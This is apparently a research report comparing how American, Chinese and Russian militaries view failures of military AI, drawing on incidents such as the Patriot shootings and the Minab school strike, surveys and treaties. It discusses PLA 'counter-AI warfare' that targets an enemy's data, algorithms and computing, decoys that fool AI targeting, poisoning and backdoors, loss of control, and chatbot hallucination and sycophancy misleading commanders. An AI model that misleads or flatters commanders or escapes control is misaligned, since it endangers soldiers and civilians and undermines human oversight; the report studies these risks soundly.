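Patriot is an American radar and missile system that defends troops against air attack. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, found three main weaknesses behind these incidents.

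Military aircraft carry transponders that identify them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. This system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems were also so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suits heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to deliberate, but in 30 days of war the crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

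This is the problem of rare targets again. The crews fired at all nine missiles and at two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. Yet they wrongly fired on a friendly aircraft in only about one sortie in 20,000. To expect less than one such error in a campaign of that size, the Army would need an error rate below 1 in 41,000. Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about 123,000 sorties without an error to support that figure.

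Central Command blamed the first shooting on a faulty transponder in the Tornado and said that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to Aviation Week, which would mean that the procedures were part of the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Neither of the other accounts mentions this cause. European and Russian authors now warn that AI will cause this kind of skill loss, though here the Army's training priorities seem to have caused it.

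The Patriot shootings are good evidence about crews who trust a machine, weak links between systems, and rare targets, which would all remain problems with better software. They aren't evidence about learned models, because Patriot's software followed rules written by people. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would probably have helped in Iraq. But the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control and used it to overrule a correct identification.

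### Recognition trials and Project Maven

A trial of an experimental US Air Force targeting program is one of the clearest public examples of distribution shift. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, describes it in the words of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but it still reported 90% confidence.

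An operator who trusted the program's stated confidence would have expected 10 errors in 100 identifications but encountered 75. The European white paper recommends checking whether a program's accuracy matches its stated confidence. That check would have revealed the fault, but only if it used data from the second sensor. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That is a fair explanation of the low accuracy, but no training set covers every input a program will receive.

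The evidence is one general's spoken summary, which does not include the number of trials, and others have since overstated it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test in which the Air Force changed the sensor and the angle.

Livingstone also gives accuracy figures for Maven, which she attributes to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are second-hand and at least two years old, and may not apply to the version that Central Command used in 2026. They also don't include the false-alarm rate, and accuracy would be below 60% in a campaign with more bad weather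 than the test had.

Judging by the published figures, Maven would have failed the British test that AI should be at least as reliable as the people it replaces. The Army valued it for speed. According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A commander might reasonably accept a less accurate recogniser if analysts check what it finds, but the more they check, the more staff they need.

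### Attack plans and drones since 2025

The same trade-off appeared in a 2025 Air Force experiment called DASH-2, in which AI programs planned how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Freedberg reports in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* that the programs produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked. In TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who described the trial said that a program might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

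An officer could easily miss that mistake, because every item in the plan exists and the aircraft can carry the weapon. If checking one plan takes ten minutes, checking 60 takes ten hours, however quickly the software wrote them. The general expected later versions to handle such details but said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official named Cropsey recommends limiting AI to narrow tasks, where operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This would help people catch large errors, but it would help less with the infrared weapon, because the flawed plan looks much like a good one.

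In Livingstone's article, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when an enemy can't hide its vehicles. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

Matviyuk's admission is believable because his company builds such drones and he wants them to become more autonomous. But he gave no test results, and he speaks for one company on one side of the war. The Russian engineering papers of 2025 contain no cases from the war, so they neither confirm nor contradict his account.

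Camouflage defeats a drone's target-recognition software, while jamming cuts the operator's link or the drone's positioning signal and leaves that software intact. The two failures may look the same to the crew, who may never learn which one occurred if the drone's last pictures are lost with it. Counts of drones that missed are therefore weak evidence about AI unless someone has recovered the video.

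### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Livingstone gives at least 168, and a United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

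The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded them in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. Outsiders therefore know about the causes mostly from unnamed officials, often through one news outlet's summary of another's reporting.

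Reports agree most about the problems with the data. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's main finding was that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the site caused a targeting error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst identified the school in a 2019 note, but the people choosing targets never saw it because the systems were not connected. Government auditors pointed out long-standing faults in the target database in 2020, and its replacement is years late.

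Later reporting suggests that the reviewers had more reason to doubt the target than early accounts indicated. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources in March who said that people were at fault. It added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts for users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

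AI's role is the least certain. On 18 September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. According to Torpey, the officials described a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude, which ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Livingstone. None of these reports says that a model misidentified the school in an image. If a program receives data that wrongly labels a site as a naval base, it will rank the site as a naval base even if the ranking itself works perfectly.

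The alerts make this an odd case of automation bias because, if both accounts are correct, officials accepted the software's recommendation but dismissed its warning. Training them to distrust AI might have helped them question the recommendation, but it might also have made them more likely to dismiss the warning. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and flags anything unusual.

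The speed of the campaign may have contributed. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days. If comparing satellite pictures took half an hour per target, checking the first 1,000 would take 500 analyst-hours, which about sixty analysts could complete in one working day. Planners could also have started before the war, so speed alone is a poor excuse for not checking a fixed site next to a known base.

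*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems mostly performed as programmed, but that people may be unable to keep up with them. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, argues that leaders confused fast, large-scale strikes with military victory. An accuracy test would not detect that error. According to Liu, *PLA Daily* said in April, before the reports about ignored alerts, that the same campaign had validated military AI's strategic value.

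*Bloomberg раскрыл роль ИИ в ударе США по школе в Иране* (2026), from Russia's military television channel Zvezda, lists faulty intelligence, old satellite pictures and excessive trust in AI as possible causes of the US strike on a school in Iran. Russia has an obvious motive to publicise an American disaster, so the broadcast is weak evidence of how far Russian officers trust their own systems.

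### Which predictions have come true

These cases have different causes, and several have more than one.

| Case | Software | Data | People | Enemy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Rules suited to a different kind of attack | Failed transponders, weak links | Trained to trust the system | None reported |
| Air Force trial, 2021 | Overconfident in unfamiliar conditions | Wrong training data | Supplied that data | None |
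| DASH-2, 2025 | Plans overlooked the weather | Not reported | Found the errors | None |
| Ukrainian drones, 2026 | Misses more than half of targets | Not reported | Make the final decision | Camouflage |
| Minab, 2026 | No recognition error reported | Outdated target record | Reportedly ignored alerts | None reported |

Distribution shift has appeared in a trial and, if the Maven figures are right, in a system that soldiers use. Camouflage defeats recognisers in Ukraine. Too much trust in automation contributed to deaths in 2003 and probably again in 2026. The false report about the Chinese ship is an example of hallucination, though that account also depends on anonymous sources.

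There are still no comparable cases of poisoned training data, swarms that provoke each other into fighting, weapons that rewrite their own rules, or commanders misled by a flattering chatbot, all of which have been predicted. This absence is only limited reassurance, because a good poisoning attack would be hard to notice, a military that noticed one would probably keep it secret, and few forces yet have large autonomous swarms that could escalate. Sycophancy would be especially hard to identify after a defeat, because a bad plan looks the same whether or not a chatbot overpraised it.

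Military authors were therefore right about several technical faults, but the two fatal cases also involved more ordinary faults. A target-recognition system could pass every test in the Pentagon's manual and still work from a target list years out of date. Keeping a database current is dull work that requires no new science, which may be why it gets less attention in journals than adversarial inputs.

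### Experiments with the public and cadets

Surveys measure belief more directly than articles do, but it matters who answers them. In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 9,000 adults from the general public, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants took the same aircraft-identification test that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets.

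Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience on a scale from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answers after the algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest.

The fall is less certain than it looks. For a person with score x, the model changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) by

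1.289x − 1.547x².

Starting from 20%, this formula gives 25% at a score of 0.42 and 16% at a score of 1. But the highest score in the study's summary table is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% figure seems to describe somebody more knowledgeable than anyone in the sample. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data for high scores.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the algorithm well. The later cadet study improved on this by counting correct and incorrect advice separately.

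In that study, the share of cadets who agreed that AI is more accurate than people was 6.9 percentage points smaller than the share who disagreed. In the comparison group, it was 26.6 points larger. Cadets were also both more worried about AI's dangers and more excited by it. But the comparison group answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets answered in 2025, so military training may not explain the whole gap.

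The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the comparison group's 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are good at a task have good reason to keep their own answers, but the cadets still followed wrong advice less often when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores.

Cadets in the study switched answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The experimenters had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it is more troubling than they suggest, because cadets who relied on the label were trusting a claim about testing that had no bearing on the advice. Labels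 on real systems should be more informative, but only if the testing behind them is sound.

### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed a more senior group for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023 he questioned officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. They read about a war with a powerful enemy in which the US Army uses a new AI system, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the system at random so he could estimate the effect of each separately. He reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them back to points on the officers' 1-to-5 scale.

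| Change in the system or its results | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.36 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of striking | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.20 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.36 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of two or fewer | −1.24 |

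Civilian deaths mattered almost three times as much to officers as precision. This fits the American directive, which is mainly about unintended engagements. However, the scenario gave officers the number of civilian deaths, which they would not yet know in a real war when deciding whether to trust a system. Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI in high-level decisions, but the scenario describes a technology in use by the Army, so the results may apply more to weapons than to planning software.

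The officers' trust did not depend on which other countries had adopted the system, even China or Russia. The American public seems more sensitive to rivals, at least on whether to build AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that in a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, 39% supported developing the weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other countries were building them. Support is not the same as trust, since a person can want a weapon because a rival has one without thinking it works any better.

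In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can endorse AI weapons they don't trust. This gives some support to the idea that militaries buy AI because they fear falling behind, although officers at war colleges don't award the contracts.

Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior British officers at their staff college, whose attitudes depended on largely similar factors. None of these surveys asked Chinese or Russian officers. The roughly 2,000 Chinese and Russian participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment came from the urban public, and they classified aircraft for a survey company with nothing at stake. The published articles remain this report's main evidence of what Chinese and Russian officers believe, despite the problems of censorship and self-promotion.

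## How far the perceptions agree across rivals

Nobody has asked American, Chinese and Russian officers the same questions about AI failures, so any comparison of their views has to rely on what their militaries publish. At first sight, these texts look similar. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveys about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023, of which 132 discuss military AI. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found warnings about runaway weapons, biased training data and enemy deception, and judged them similar to warnings in American articles. Bresnick thought the doubts in the 59 Chinese articles he reviewed were largely in line with the Pentagon's, though he did not compare the two systematically.

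Two militaries can agree that an AI system is failing but disagree about the cause, the remedy, or how much the failure matters. Suppose two air forces each have a program that finds tanks in drone video, and both write that it performs badly in the field. If one blames the training pictures and the other blames enemy decoys, they will probably choose different remedies, such as collecting more pictures or buying a better sensor. One may keep the program out of combat while the other thinks fielding it late would be worse. What they do may also differ from what they have written. Agreement about the failure is the easiest kind to find, but it helps least in predicting what either air force will do.

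### Which failures each side names

In the table, "strong" means that a binding rule addresses the failure or that at least three texts by people working in the military, defence ministries or the arms industry describe it. "Thin" means that there are fewer such texts or that they discuss the failure only indirectly. "None" means that no such text was found.

| Failure | United States | Britain and the EU | China | Russia |
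|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Thin |
| Deception or tampering by an enemy | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Opacity | Strong | Strong | Strong | Thin |
| Poor data | Strong | Strong | Strong | Thin |
| Over-reliance on the machine | Strong | Thin | Strong | Thin |
| Incomplete testing | Strong | Strong | Strong | Thin |
| Loss of control | Strong | Strong | Strong, but disputed | Strong |
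| Fabricated output | Strong | Strong | Strong | None |

The United States and China match in every row, but this proves little because every rating in both columns is "strong". Chance alone would produce complete agreement between two such columns. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, therefore can't be calculated, because its formula becomes (1 − 1) ÷ (1 − 1), or zero divided by zero. A more informative comparison would need to include failures that one side stresses and the other ignores.

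The Russian column probably looks weak because so few texts are available, not because Russian officers worry less. The Chinese evidence comes from reviews of hundreds of articles, while the Russian evidence comes from about ten articles by people with military posts. Suppose that in both countries 5% of articles on military AI describe a given failure. Someone who reads 59 articles has about a 57% chance of finding at least three that do, which would be enough to count as "strong". Someone who reads ten has about a 1% chance of finding at least three and a 60% chance of finding none.

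A single Russian article may also carry more weight than a single Chinese one. More than a decade before his 2021 article on AI, Burenok led research on a concept of deterrence that later entered Russian doctrine, according to the NATO Defense College. His AI articles came out before chatbots were common, so he had little reason to mention hallucination. In 2025, when chatbots were common, Nikolaev and Abramov published their method for scoring AI in headquarters work, but their table of risks has no entry for invented answers.

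Some of the other marks are generous. For example, the Pentagon is marked "strong" for fabricated output, even though the testing manual that mentions hallucinations excludes generative AI.

The sources disagree about how much Chinese writers worry about losing control of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals. It found plenty about scarce data, hallucination and enemy tampering, but little about AI escaping human control or about unintended escalation, both common subjects in Western writing. Yet Takagi found *PLA Daily* authors who warned of unmanned weapons acting against their operators' intentions, of accidental first strikes, and of fighting that moves too fast for political leaders to stop.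 Most of the scholars Bresnick cites also worried about strategic stability.

Chinese interest in the subject may have faded after 2023, but the choice of texts explains at least part of the disagreement between the studies. Bresnick searched for words such as "deterrence", and Takagi read essays on theory. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on academic journals, where an engineer writing about correcting sonar data has no reason to mention escalation. The term "control" may also have different meanings across the studies. RAND's phrase "uncontrolled AI agency" suggests a system that pursues its own aims, while one author Takagi read wanted to prevent flaws in a weapon's design and manufacture.

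The RAND comparison is also weak because it sets PLA journals against Western literature in general. Civilians write much of that literature, and many of them study advanced AI for a living. Pentagon testing manuals are a closer equivalent to the PLA journals, and they also deal mainly with weapons and models that malfunction. Part of the apparent gap between China and the West over runaway AI may therefore be a gap between military engineers and civilian AI researchers, which probably exists inside the United States too.

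### The same complaint with different causes

All sides complain about data, but for different reasons. American officials mostly worry that a model trained on data from one setting will fail in another. In the 2021 Air Force trial, for instance, a new sensor and viewing angle made a targeting program much less accurate. Chinese authors worry that China has no recent combat data. Wang and colleagues found that the shortage was still prominent in 2024 and 2025, especially for complex air combat and for underwater operations, where sensors are limited.

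The Russian specialists whom Gnatik quotes complain that data is ambiguous. Too much data would be the more expected complaint, since Russia's forces have been fighting in Ukraine on a large scale since 2022 and must have a great many recordings.

These causes point to different remedies. A military with fresh combat recordings can retrain its models on them, and the American directive requires that weapons allow this to be done quickly. Chinese researchers propose collecting data from more kinds of exercise, standardising measurements across systems, generating synthetic data, and using models with fewer parameters that can learn from small samples. Several of these proposals appeared in the articles of 2020 to 2022, so the PLA's researchers don't seem to think that anyone has solved the problem since. Unlike combat recordings, synthetic data has the drawback that whoever writes the simulation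 decides what the enemy looks like.

Over-reliance on machines has at least as many supposed causes. The American reviewers of the Patriot shootings blamed a largely automatic system and crews the Army had trained to trust it. PLA authors blame officers who don't understand AI, as well as failings the PLA already admits. Its phrase "five incapables" describes officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces or manage the unexpected. Glukhov, the Russian military lawyer, blamed the lack of legal protection for an officer who overrules the machine.

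Officers who can't recognise bad advice need a course in AI, while those who recognise it but fear punishment for rejecting it need legal protection. Some Chinese scholars whom Wang and colleagues cite say that AI also makes mistakes no person would make, and that users overlook them because they are hard to imagine. Neither remedy addresses this problem, for which examples of such mistakes would probably help more than general warnings. A proposed PLA library of cases of people and machines working together could include some.

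Other Chinese researchers want software to adapt its recommendations to the user, for example to his field of interest or the stage of his decision. This might make good advice easier to follow, but it could also worsen the "information cocoon" that *PLA Daily* warned of in its article on sycophancy, since a program tailored to what a commander usually looks for can easily leave out other information.

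The most popular remedy is to leave the final decision to a person. Lieutenant General He Lei of the PLA called in 2024 for tight limits on AI in war and for keeping life-and-death authority with people, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). American officials use similar words, though their directive does not require a person to make that decision. Glukhov's exception for defending a command post closely resembles the directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems, and both relax control when a person has the least time to notice a mistake.

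### Chinese and Russian ideas about war

The closest thing to a direct comparison of Chinese and Russian writing is Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), which covers AI's place in war rather than its faults. They drew on military journals, academic articles, books and newspapers from January 2014 to October 2024. They coded references to AI by theme, then condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the essential beliefs about war that underlie each country's debate. Four of the six Chinese assumptions can be matched fairly easily with four of the seven Russian ones.

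| Subject | Chinese assumption | Russian assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI transforms the networks that link sensors, weapons and commanders | AI makes automated command systems more capable |
| Robots | Unmanned and autonomous weapons take over more of the fighting | Robots fill the battlefield, some of them fully autonomous |
| What decides a war | "Supremacy of intelligence", including attacks on the enemy's thinking | Information superiority |
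| Military power | AI changes its nature | AI brings a revolutionary improvement |
| No direct counterpart | New kinds of military unit; war by economic, cyber and psychological means | A cheap answer to stronger rivals; deterrence and strategic stability; sovereignty as a great power |

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian and Chinese views of AI are close but do not amount to a shared idea of warfare. Russian authors fit AI into older theories, generally treat it as a tool that supports the commander, and see it more as a threat than as an opportunity. Chinese authors expect big changes in how armies are organised, expect people and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence", and think AI could let China overtake the United States.

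This difference probably matters for reliability. If AI only prepares information for a commander, as Russian authors describe, he can in principle compare its report with others and reject it. If he and the AI have worked out a plan together over several hours, as Chinese authors imagine, he is no longer an independent check on it, and an error may be hard to trace to either of them. The same hallucination could therefore do more harm in the second case.

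None of the 13 core assumptions is about AI going wrong, but Puranen and Kukkola were studying what authors think AI will do for military power, so this isn't evidence that Chinese and Russian authors ignore the subject. They mention that Russian authors have discussed the ethical risks of AI in combat since the early 2020s and expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. The difference between six assumptions and seven means very little, because another pair of readers could reasonably have merged the Russian assumptions about information superiority and sovereignty. In describing their method, Puranen and Kukkola don't report the number of texts or any check by a second coder.

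### Rank and conduct

Puranen and Kukkola find that fear of falling behind the United States shapes the debate in both countries. Hegseth's AI strategy also puts speed first. Prominent figures in all three powers therefore see unreliable AI as a smaller risk than slow adoption. Of the five kinds of agreement, this one discourages caution the most, because each country can cite the others as its reason to hurry.

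Takagi asked why Chinese authors who know AI's faults so well still want the PLA to depend on it. He answers that they expect AI to create new forms of war in which present difficulties lose their importance. He illustrates this with early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses left more manure on the streets than anyone knew how to deal with, until motor cars replaced the horses and the problem disappeared. This is a weak argument for tolerating unreliable AI, because cars had to work before anyone could give up horses, and they brought dangers of their own.

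The published counts don't show how high reliability ranks. Takagi counted 40 articles about AI in military decisions, 27 about unmanned weapons, 14 about influencing people's thinking and 10 about awareness of the battlefield, but he writes only that "many" articles mention the dangers of AI. A mention could be an article's central argument or a token sentence before the conclusion. A proper measure would record each time an author weighs a fault against a benefit, and which the author thinks is more important.

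Evidence about what militaries do is even less balanced. The Pentagon pays researchers to attack its own AI but has also cut the office that checks its weapons tests. Probasco and colleagues found that PLA purchase notices emphasise AI that would counter perceived American advantages, above all by detecting ships and submarines and counteracting satellites. These purchases respond to a rival's strengths rather than to AI's faults. Both militaries set short deadlines for new AI. The Russian articles contain no comparable record of what was bought or tested.

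### Why the warnings resemble one another

The warnings could be similar for three reasons. Militaries may use much the same technology, which fails in much the same ways. Rivals may read American documents and repeat the warnings in them. Or AI researchers everywhere may learn the same terms from the same civilian literature and use them whether or not they have seen a system fail.

Rivals have the opportunity to copy. A Chinese document site carries the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI with a date of 27 February, so the text was available to Chinese readers almost at once. But only the title is in Chinese, and the listing doesn't show that anybody in the PLA read the guidebook. Citations are better evidence. Jin and Bao refer to American test conferences, and Mikheev and colleagues draw on RAND's work. Some of the 59 articles Bresnick read are about how other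 militaries, mostly the American one, developed particular systems, and several describe publicly reported American tests.

Dates can rule out some copying. The Chinese authors who called exhaustive testing infeasible wrote before the 2025 guidebook, so they can't have taken the idea from it. They could have taken it from an older American text or worked it out themselves, since the point is fairly obvious to anyone who tries to write a test plan.

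Shared errors would be stronger evidence of a common source than shared correct claims, because authors working independently are less likely to make the same unusual mistake. If other Russian authors repeated Burenok's miscount of the Pentagon's ethical principles, they probably relied on him or on the same news site and never looked at the American document.

A shared vocabulary explains the most general complaints well, including most of Bresnick's 20 examples. Some of the resemblance may also come from how he sorted the Chinese complaints. He used six English headings, such as "robustness" and "controllability", which are standard terms in Western discussions of trustworthy AI. An analyst who sorts Chinese texts into Western categories will tend to find Western concerns in them. He could reduce the problem by having a Chinese-speaking colleague devise the categories from the articles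 alone, and then sorting American texts in the same way.

Local detail is the best sign that authors are describing their own experience. The naval academics at Dalian who complained about records kept on paper did not take that complaint from US military documents. Zhang and colleagues called hallucination serious in a paper about building a military chatbot, so they had probably seen it happen. On other subjects, the Chinese authors can hardly have seen failures themselves. Wang and colleagues looked for AI that speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, or that coordinates groups of machines, and found only conceptual discussion and no sign of systems in use.

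The three explanations therefore seem to apply to different complaints. Shared technology probably explains the warnings about hallucination. Chinese writers' reading of American and other Western work explains some of the proposed test methods and control schemes, and a shared vocabulary explains much of the language about explainability and trust. The complaints about paper records and missing combat data are Chinese in origin, so none of the three explanations is needed for them.

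Comparing military articles on AI with civilian ones from the same country would make this less of a guess. Suppose 60% of Chinese military articles on AI mention explainability. If 60% of the civilian articles do too, the military writers are probably using the common language of the AI field, but if only 20% do, something about military work makes the subject more pressing. The same comparison in Russia would show whether Burenok's concern with machines that rewrite their own rules is specific to military writers or shared by Russian civilians who write about AI.

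The Pentagon may also have unintentionally created a way to test how much foreign warnings rely on its annual weapons-testing reports when it took them off its website. Authors abroad who drew examples from those reports will have to find others, and their warnings should become vaguer, while authors who describe faults from their own trials should carry on as before. The effect could take years to appear because some journals publish slowly. Puranen and Kukkola expect a change in American views to alter Chinese and Russian ones, and note that the influence also runs the other way.

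### Another military's faults as targets

Even complete agreement about how AI fails would not give rivals a common interest in fixing it. Defense One describes a PLA concept called "counter-AI warfare", which treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. In May 2025 *PLA Daily* divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued for attacking all of them at once.

In a PLA exercise at Zhurihe, one side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook decoy guns for real ones. That side gave away its positions by firing and lost more than half of its firing units. The winning commander gave this explanation for the loss, and it is unclear from the published account how much of the mistake was due to the software and how much to the people using it.

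The PLA worries about the same parts of its own systems that appear as targets on the *PLA Daily* list. Wang and colleagues found Chinese authors who feared false signals and maps, hidden backdoors in software, and attacks on computing centres or power plants. The overlap is unsurprising because an engineer who learns how to protect a Chinese recognition system from decoys also learns something about fooling an American one. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its drills so that pilots could practise telling them apart.

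Other militaries can also use this knowledge both to protect their own systems and to attack an opponent's. DARPA's red team attacks American systems to protect them, but its findings could also help in attacking foreign systems of similar design. In Russia, Sergeantov and his co-authors wrote about attacking the other side's command system.

Militaries have a reason to keep some faults out of print. Suppose American and Chinese recognition systems share a weakness and only one side has found it. That side can repair its own system and exploit the other's, but it would lose the chance to exploit the weakness by publishing it. The faults that every country discusses openly are therefore likely to be too general to exploit, such as poor performance in fog. Open literature can make rivals look more alike than they are, because each leaves out the specific weaknesses it hopes to use.

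Rivals do, however, share an interest in avoiding some failures. A force that deceives an enemy's targeting program can't control what the program will target instead, and if that is a nuclear command post or a crowded building, the force may regret the deception. Fabricated output can also hurt both sides without either planning it. China, for example, had nothing to gain from the American chatbot's mistake about its ship.

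## What governments have agreed about military AI

Rival governments that share an interest in avoiding some AI failures could promise one another to guard against them. In some ways, a diplomatic text that addresses these failures is stronger evidence of concern than a journal article, because any government negotiating the text can object to the wording. But a refusal is ambiguous, because a government that rejects a clause on testing may think the tests are pointless, or it may test its own weapons carefully and object only to other countries having a say in how it does so.

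### Declarations that bind nobody

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference in Geneva. China urged all countries to keep improving the technology's safety, reliability and controllability, to get better at assessing it, and to make sure that people can halt a weapon at any time. Chinese engineers were raising the same problems in journals in those years. But the paper contains no method of testing and no specific commitments by China. China also called on countries not to seek absolute military advantage, presumably with the United States in mind.

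The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, finalised in November 2023, sets out specific technical and training measures. Governments that endorse it agree that military AI should go through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also train users to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Several of these points closely resemble the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, which is the fullest international text on reliability, but China and Russia, the two rivals whose support would matter most, have not.

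The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. They warned that a military could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly, and that "premature adoption without sufficient research, testing and assurance" could cause harm. The call leaves each government to decide how to balance these risks, a trade-off that recurs throughout Hegseth's AI strategy. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number of governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer blueprint that includes safeguards against malfunctions.

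The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's declaration, and that the United States and China declined even though it was non-binding. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories.

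The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media: governments support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules. He was explaining other governments' behaviour, so this is not a reason that Washington or Beijing gave. It is also worth checking whether the description fits. Suppose two countries can each test their weapons thoroughly or rush them into service, with these results:

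| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |

A country gains a point by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by testing. Suppose rushed weapons fail often enough that their owner loses c points. A country that rushes then scores 4 − c if its rival tests and 2 − c if its rival rushes, so testing is better in either case when c is greater than 1. The country would then test even without an agreement.

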